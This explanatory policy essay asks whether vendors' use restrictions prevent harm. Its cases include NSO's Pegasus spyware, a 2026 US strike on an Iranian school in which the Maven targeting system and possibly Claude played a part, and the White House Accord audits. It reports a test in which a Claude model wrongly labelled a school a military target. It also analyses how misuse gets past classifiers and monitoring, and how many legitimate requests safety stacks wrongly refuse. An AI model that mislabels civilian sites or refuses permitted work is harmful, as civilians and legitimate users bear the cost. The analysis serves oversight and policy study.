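After each new report of abuse, the clauses let NSO say that it sold to vetted governments for lawful purposes, that misuse would break the contract, and that it did not operate Pegasus. Evidence from the WhatsApp case weakened the last claim. According to testimony that WhatsApp cited, a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps. NSO also said it could not see whom its customers targeted unless it investigated and the customers handed over their logs. Not knowing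 the targets protected customers' secrets and meant that NSO seldom had to refuse anyone in particular.

The US government did not accept the defence. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, saying it had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target journalists, activists and others. The listing cut NSO off from much American technology. Moody's, a credit rating agency, warned that NSO might default on its debts, and in 2022 the company replaced its chief executive and cut about 100 jobs. A group of American investors bought control in 2025.

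Israel's defence ministry, which licenses these exports, also tightened its own terms in December 2021. Buyers now had to sign a declaration that defined terrorism and serious crime more narrowly and made clear that criticising a government was neither. The ministry can refuse or withdraw a licence, so it can enforce the declaration even against a customer that NSO would prefer to keep.

The journalists have had much less success than the American authorities or WhatsApp. El Faro's staff sued NSO in California in November 2022 and asked the court to order NSO to delete their data and name the customer. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 as "entirely foreign", and an appeals court revived it. On 30 September 2026 another judge dismissed it again because the journalists had not shown that it belonged in California. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's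 *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. After almost four years, no court has decided whether NSO owes the journalists anything, and they still have no official answer about who spied on them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

NSO's customers allegedly broke their contracts. The harm in Minab did not depend on a breach, and several organisations took part in the process that led to it.

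The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said that a preliminary US military inquiry had found within two weeks that American forces hit the school. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported 182. Airwars notes that by June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians, though it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

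Information about the causes comes mostly from anonymous officials. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people planning the strike never saw the note.

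Someone entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that officials told Bloomberg left less time for checks. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch.

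Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports a more serious allegation from CNN's sources. They say senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and did so for "expediency". If this is accurate, more accurate software would not have helped, because the system displayed a warning and commanders chose to ignore it.

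Maven combines intelligence from other sources and, according to remarks by the Pentagon's AI chief in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also proposes which unit should strike and how. The false label on the school came from older databases, and nothing public shows that Maven created it, so Maven's part is narrower than some headlines suggest. Investigators complained, according to Bloomberg, that some staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. It isn't clear why they expected that.

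Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not in charge of the data in Maven or of spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people who knew the company's contracts agreed that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. This shows that such a check was possible, but not that the company had a duty to supply one earlier. A clause that leaves data quality to the customer protects civilians only if the people using the system know they must check the data.

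Claude's part is unknown. The Decoder reported that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no released evidence connects it with this target. In June 2026 Amodei said in a Bloomberg interview that Anthropic had no access and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He also said he thought the principle that "a human makes the final decision" had been obeyed in this case. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that these statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on general knowledge of how officers approve strikes, which would make his belief reasonable but would not tell him how closely anyone examined this target.

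In simulations run by Vals, an AI testing company, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a primary school in Iran a military target between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). That model came out after the February strike, so the result can't explain what happened then. But a supplier would now be expected to tell a military customer about this danger.

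| Party | Its part | What it knew or says it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supplied Claude, one of the models in Maven | Does not know how the military used Claude |
| Palantir | Built Maven | Says the data was not its responsibility |
| Intelligence analysts | Maintained records on the site | One noted changes in 2019, in a separate system |
| Commanders | Approved the strikes | Reportedly bypassed warnings of old intelligence |
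| Central Command, after the strike | Holds the investigation's findings | Has let only a few officers see them |

Each organisation can truthfully describe its own part without explaining the whole failure. Only the military could combine these accounts, and it has been slow to do so. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual review, in which intelligence analysts study all the evidence on a strike. One US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that stage. The investigator submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late November.

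Amnesty International (2026) concluded in March that the United States had broken the law of war by failing to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Both findings concern the state, and neither establishes that a particular officer is guilty or that Palantir or Anthropic broke any law.

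Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was unlikely to prevent this strike. Dorsey and her co-authors had warned just before the war that the limit might not cover targeting systems that fall short of full autonomy but still weaken human judgement. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, made a related point in June when he asked whether a thousand targets were "the right targets". A restriction meant to protect human judgement would have to set conditions for approving a strike, such as a maximum age for the intelligence and a named person who has checked for civilians. It should also require the integrator and the customer to tell the developer when its model was part of a process that killed civilians. Anthropic would then have learned something about Minab, even if the details stayed secret.

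### When a rule satisfies everyone but changes little

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because others expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work. This reassures outsiders while practice stays much the same. In 1992 Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law, studying how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but didn't define compliance clearly. Many responded with symbolic compliance, creating equal opportunity offices and written policies that showed attention to the law but left managers considerable freedom.

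Edelman's 1992 data recorded when employers adopted these structures but did not measure whether they then discriminated less. In 2011 she and four colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more likely to treat an employer's policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether the policies worked. A symbolic rule can therefore reduce a company's legal risk as well as improve its image.

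Some of these structures do change outcomes. In a 2006 study of 708 private employers over three decades, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making a particular person or committee responsible for progress did considerably more. This suggests that an AI developer should give a named executive the authority to suspend a customer, and judge that executive partly on what happens after a credible complaint.

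NSO's record partly fits the theory. Its policy impressed few of its critics, and journalists remained targets while it was in force. But NSO did cut off some customers, which it would not have done if the policy were purely symbolic. Its later reporting looks more symbolic. TechCrunch noted that NSO's January 2026 transparency report, unlike its 2021 report, included no figures for customers rejected, suspended or terminated.

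Minab shows a different problem, which Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described in 2012. An organisation may follow a rule faithfully even though the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. If an officer did approve the strike, the military followed the principle that a human decides, and an auditor who only checked for signatures would have found full compliance. But the approval was meant to protect civilians, and it did not do so on this target.

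### Holding a company to its word

Defenders of public promises reply that even an insincere promise gives other people a standard to hold its maker to. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found some support for this in a 2005 study of human rights treaties. Governments that ratified the treaties often behaved no better afterwards, and sometimes behaved worse. But countries with stronger links to international campaign groups tended to improve, perhaps because activists could confront governments with their own commitments. States are not companies, and the countries with stronger links may have differed in other ways, so the study is at best suggestive evidence about AI developers.

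Courts can sometimes hold a company to a promise too. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let an activist, Marc Kasky, pursue false advertising claims over Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. A developer that falsely told customers it monitored its model for use in surveillance could face a similar claim, or action by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. This risk also encourages companies to make vague promises that are hard to test in court, such as saying they take misuse seriously.

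Journalists and employees also need some access to the facts. The Guardian could compare Microsoft's terms with the Israeli unit's conduct because it had sources who knew what the unit stored. NSO's customers kept their targets secret, so researchers had to find infected phones one by one. On a classified network, even Anthropic's staff couldn't compare the Pentagon's conduct with the company's promise. A promise is useful there only if someone outside the chain of command can see the logs.

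### Private limits and public law

Gantt, a Harvard law student, thinks companies should not set these limits for a government at all. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026), he supports Anthropic's two limits but objects that nobody elected the company's leaders. A new chief executive could weaken the limits, and shareholders might press for that after Anthropic's planned stock market listing. He also fears that private limits make legislation less likely. He argues that if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, voters would have learned less about its plans and Congress would have felt less pressure to act.

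He cites the 1970s as a precedent, when a Senate inquiry exposed domestic surveillance by US intelligence agencies and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. On this view, a false sense of protection is more dangerous than an obvious gap. Amazon's moratorium on police use of its face recognition gives the view some support. The company said in 2020 that a one-year pause might give Congress time to write rules, but Congress did not write them. However, Congress often fails to regulate technology even when no company has offered a limit, so the moratorium may not have been the reason.

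The history also shows that waiting can do harm, since agencies had spied on Americans for decades before the inquiry exposed them. In 2026 the public learned of the dispute over bulk data largely because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Gantt concedes that the standoff drew attention, and his argument is much stronger against secret limits than against published ones. A developer could answer part of his argument by publishing each limit it negotiates with a government and reporting when either side changes it.

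Dorsey and her co-authors see company limits as support for public rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for about a decade without agreeing on binding limits. The academics warned that if Anthropic gave way, efforts to reach a treaty could stall and other companies might conclude that responsible design doesn't pay. Chatham House points out that nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research have binding international rules, which took decades of diplomacy, and that the United States and China have shown little interest in such rules for AI. A company that waits for a treaty before setting limits may supply models without them for many years.

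The case for private limits is strongest where the law permits the harm, as it may with the purchased location records. Minab is different because the law already required commanders to verify the target. Another contractual ban would have added little to that duty. The families lack a published investigation and a court that will hear them, and a vendor can't give them either. Congress could provide both by setting a deadline for publishing the findings of such investigations and letting victims claim compensation when US forces hit civilians by mistake.

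## Estimating whether a given restriction prevents harm

Where the law permits a harm, a private restriction is worth defending only if it prevents some of that harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction, but we can split the question of whether it prevents harm into smaller questions and give a rough number for each. Many of these numbers will be guesses, but writing them down lets people who disagree about a restriction see which guesses they disagree about.

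### Naming the harm and the provider's share

The harm has to be defined narrowly enough to count. "Mass surveillance" is too broad, but an investigator could in principle count the maps of a city's residents that military analysts make from purchased location records. The definition should cover what happens to people as well as breaches of contract, because a customer can keep to the contract and still cause harm, as apparently happened in Minab.

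The next step is to estimate how much of the harm involves this provider's model. Suppose analysts would make 500 such maps a year if no supplier objected, 100 of them with this model. Even a perfectly effective restriction could then directly prevent only a fifth of the harm.

### The five terms

For the 100 uses that would pass through the provider, someone judging the limit needs five more estimates, each a share between 0 and 1:

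| Term | What it measures | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| a, deterred | Intended uses that customers give up because of the limit | Customers' instructions to their own staff |
| b, blocked | Attempted uses that the safety stack stops | Attack tests on the version in service |
| d, detected in time | Unblocked uses that someone finds before they do the harm | Known breaches compared with a random sample of other traffic |
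| r, stopped once detected | Uses detected in time that the provider actually ends | The provider's record in past cases |
| s, carried out anyway | Deterred, blocked or stopped uses that the customer completes through another supplier | Investigations of banned users, and rivals' terms |

The share of harm prevented is then:

[1 − (1−a)(1−b)(1−d·r)]·(1−s)

Customers attempt a share 1−a of the intended uses despite the limit, and a share 1−b of those attempts gets past the safety stack. To stop a use after that, the provider has to both find it and end it, so a share 1−d·r of the unblocked uses continues. Multiplying these three shares gives the share of intended uses that succeeds at this provider, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share that doesn't. Multiplying by 1−s then removes the uses that customers complete elsewhere.

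If a provider can neither block nor detect a use, the formula reduces to a·(1−s). Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Gov, except for any requests the model's training led it to refuse. Anthropic's restriction could prevent surveillance only to the extent that officials obeyed it and did not run the same analysis on another model.

Estimating d, the share of breaches a provider detects in time to prevent harm, is difficult because it requires a count of the breaches nobody found. Suppose a provider confirms 400 breaches in a month among conversations its classifiers flagged. Reviewers then check a random 100,000 of its 10 million unflagged conversations and find six more. That suggests the provider missed about 600 breaches and detected roughly 40 per cent. Because the sample contained only six breaches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 65 per cent. The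 provider would also have to exclude from the 400 any breaches it found too late. The method fails if reviewers can't recognise the forbidden use either, which is likely with a plain request for a list of phones.

Deterrence is even harder to estimate, because a customer who drops a planned use because of a restriction may leave no record of it with the provider. A contract can produce some evidence by requiring the customer to include the limit in its staff instructions and show them to the provider. If an agency never told its analysts about a limit, the limit can't have deterred many of them.

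### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. It takes 100 uses that customers would attempt if the provider had no limit, and compares three levels of enforcement:

| Provider's measures | a | b | d | r | Stopped at this provider | Prevented if s = 0.9 | Prevented if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
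| Contract and monitoring | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 46 | 5 | 32 |
| Contract, monitoring and blocking | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 78 | 8 | 55 |

In the last row, the contract deters 10 of the 100 uses, and the safety stack blocks 54 of the other 90. Of the 36 that get through, the provider detects 18 in time and ends about 14, so about 22 succeed. If customers complete nine tenths of the 78 stopped uses through another supplier, the restriction prevents only about 8.

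A contract alone prevents 9 uses when substitution is hard, slightly more than the full set of controls prevents when substitution is easy. A provider facing easy substitution might therefore do more good by persuading rivals to adopt the same limit than by improving its own classifiers. Someone who knows only that s lies between 0.3 and 0.9 should report the result for the last row as 8 to 55, or 2 to 11 per cent of the 500 maps from all suppliers.

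### Where the formula misleads

The example holds a at 0.1 in every row, although customers who know that someone reads the logs are less likely to try a forbidden use. If monitoring raised a to 0.3, the provider in the second row would stop 58 uses instead of 46. But some of the customers this deterred would go elsewhere, which would also raise s.

The formula also assumes that users who get past one control are no better than average at getting past the next. But someone skilled enough to fool a classifier is probably also good at hiding from investigators. Suppose half the users are careless and half are careful. The provider blocks 90 per cent of the careless users' attempts and later stops 70 per cent of the rest. For careful users, the figures are 30 and 10 per cent. The averages are the same as in the last row, but the provider now stops 70 uses instead of 78. It stops only 37 per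 cent of the careful users' attempts, which may be the most damaging.

The variable s does not account for the value of delay. Suppose a surveillance programme would run for two years, and the customer needs six months to move to another supplier. With s = 1, the formula gives no prevention, but the restriction would still prevent a quarter of the surveillance, provided the customer had no model to use during those six months. The Pentagon had no such gap, because it kept Claude while it prepared replacements. For a single attack, a delay helps only if the target uses the time to improve its defences or the attacker loses interest.

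One provider's limit can also lead rivals to adopt similar ones, which lowers s. If a competitor's limit reduced s from 0.9 to 0.6, the full set of controls would prevent 31 uses instead of 8. It might also restrain customers who had never used the first provider. OpenAI's March amendment may be an example of this, while Anthropic's designation may discourage other vendors from adopting limits.

Finally, the formula leaves out the legitimate work that a limit blocks. Suppose customers send a million legitimate requests alongside the 100 forbidden ones, and the safety stack wrongly refuses 500 of them (0.05 per cent). When s is 0.9, adding the block raises the number of prevented uses from about 5 to about 8, so there are about 150 wrong refusals for each extra prevented use. When s is 0.3, there are about 22. Even 150 wrong refusals would be easy to justify if they stopped one biological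 weapon, but hard to justify if they stopped one batch of spam.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to withhold because anyone can download them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index of ability. On this index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The gap in scores is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

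Open-weight models are further behind in cyber ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months by August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These estimates don't show the gap closing, despite the Semafor headline, and differences in method or the timing of releases could explain the small variation between them.

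These figures measure how long ago a closed model had the same ability, so they are an uncertain guide to when open models will match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), published on a personal site, matched an open model, GLM-5.2, with a closed one released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the same index where Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure how long open models would need to gain the other nine points.

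Lags also vary widely over time. Since 2023, Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones, have trailed American models by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI.

### Which forbidden uses the gap affects

The gap between open and closed models protects people only from harmful uses that need nearly the best model available. Once an open model is good enough for a harmful task, it doesn't matter how far ahead the closed models are.

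The gap matters most clearly in exploit writing. In Anthropic's Firefox test, a newer Claude model succeeded about ten times as often as an older one, so an attacker who has to use a weaker model may lose most of the benefit. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, whose classifiers block this work, on 9 November 2026. If the lag stays at six to seven months, open models will reach a similar level around May or June 2027. Until then, security companies with access to the unrestricted version can find and fix flaws before most attackers have an equally good tool. The restriction's value depends heavily on how many flaws they fix.

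Propaganda and phishing need fluent text, which open models have been able to write for years. For instance, the Chinese smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi was part of a programme that ran Chinese models on its own machines. One provider's ban on such uses probably has a high s, although it can still take away an operator's preferred tool and give investigators a lead.

Mapping people's movements from purchased location records requires the records, database code and a model to sort through the results. The records are probably harder to get than the best model. The phone surveillance system in Mali already ran on local machines with a different model from the one that helped write its software. Restricting the sale of location records could therefore prevent more of this harm than restricting any one model.

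The Pentagon analyst is a special case because the department can buy the best closed models from Anthropic's competitors. The time it takes to test and integrate a replacement therefore matters far more here than how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The effect of restrictions is less certain in biology. Dangerous research may need expert-level help that open models can't yet give, but the cyber estimates don't measure the gap in biology. The developers of the virology platform that Anthropic banned sent sensitive questions to more permissive models, so they evidently thought those models useful enough. A restriction could still prevent harm if the permissive models' weaker answers made an experiment fail.

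The largest open models need expensive chips, which makes all these uses somewhat harder. Criminals with little money may have to use a smaller model or pay a hosting company, which can impose its own limits. States can usually afford the chips, and smugglers have supplied them even to buyers under export controls.

### Signs that a limit works

An outsider will rarely have enough information to estimate all five terms, but some facts about a limit show whether any of them could be large:

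| Feature | Sign that the limit works | Sign that it mainly protects reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The contract defines the forbidden use by something an auditor can check | Key terms have no definition |
| Visibility | Someone outside the customer's chain of command can read the logs | The vendor sees neither requests nor answers |
| Suspension | The provider has used its right against a paying customer | The contract bars suspension or delays it until a dispute ends |
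| Enforcement data | Reports give detection times, estimates of missed breaches and what banned users did next | Reports give only the number of banned accounts |
| Exceptions | The provider publishes them with reasons | The largest customers have secret ones |
| Audit | An outsider tests this particular limit and publishes the scope | The audit covers other controls |

A suspension right that the provider has used is stronger evidence than a policy document, because suspending a customer costs the provider money. Microsoft has used such a right. So has NSO, which disconnected several customers, yet journalists remained targets of its spyware. Past suspensions therefore show that r is above zero, but reveal little about d or about what the customer did next. A lack of suspensions is ambiguous, since the customers may have obeyed.

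Visibility is probably the most informative of these features for a government contract. A provider with no access to logs can't know d. Anthropic accepted heavy financial losses to keep its two limits and still couldn't see whether the Pentagon respected them. A provider's willingness to lose money shows that it is sincere but doesn't show that the limit works.

Some exceptions to a restriction are reasonable, such as letting an army ask about weapons, so readers need to check what an exception allows before criticizing the provider for it. An exception is worrying when it exempts the customer most able to cause the harm that the restriction names. If a provider bans location tracking for millions of ordinary users but allows it for one intelligence agency, the exception may permit most of the harm.

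### The audits promised in December 2026

Six companies have agreed to bring in outside auditors, who could in principle supply some of the missing evidence. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

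On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX set a deadline of 31 December for each to form its internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

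The published commitments do not require an audit of use restrictions. The Accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, commits companies to monitoring their models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The named areas do not include surveillance or autonomous weapons. Companies must also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and could confirm all of this without reading any customer contracts.

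The classifiers that guard against dangerous cyber and biology work also enforce parts of an acceptable use policy, so an audit could produce useful evidence about b and d for those uses. The phrase "areas like" also allows a company to include surveillance in the audit, though it might not want to, because the audit could reveal how little it can see of its government customers' work.

The administration also has little reason to ask for it. Stan reports that Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies. In an audit of limits on military use, outsiders would be checking his own department's conduct.

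As cloud hosts or integrators, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir may hold the records needed to audit a use restriction, but they are not among the six companies.

Even within its scope, an audit may be weak. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. She also warns that customers might mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. A company could similarly pass an audit of its biology classifiers and cite it when someone asks about surveillance.

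Auditors also have to keep up with new models, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

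A company that wanted outside evidence about its use restrictions could add them to the auditor's task before signing the engagement. The auditor would need the largest customers' contracts, including any exceptions, and a random sample of traffic that no classifier had flagged. It should also trace a set of past allegations from first report to final decision and record how long each step took. For classified work, the auditor would need security clearances and the customer's consent. If the customer refused, the auditor could at least publish that it had not tested the restrictions on that work.
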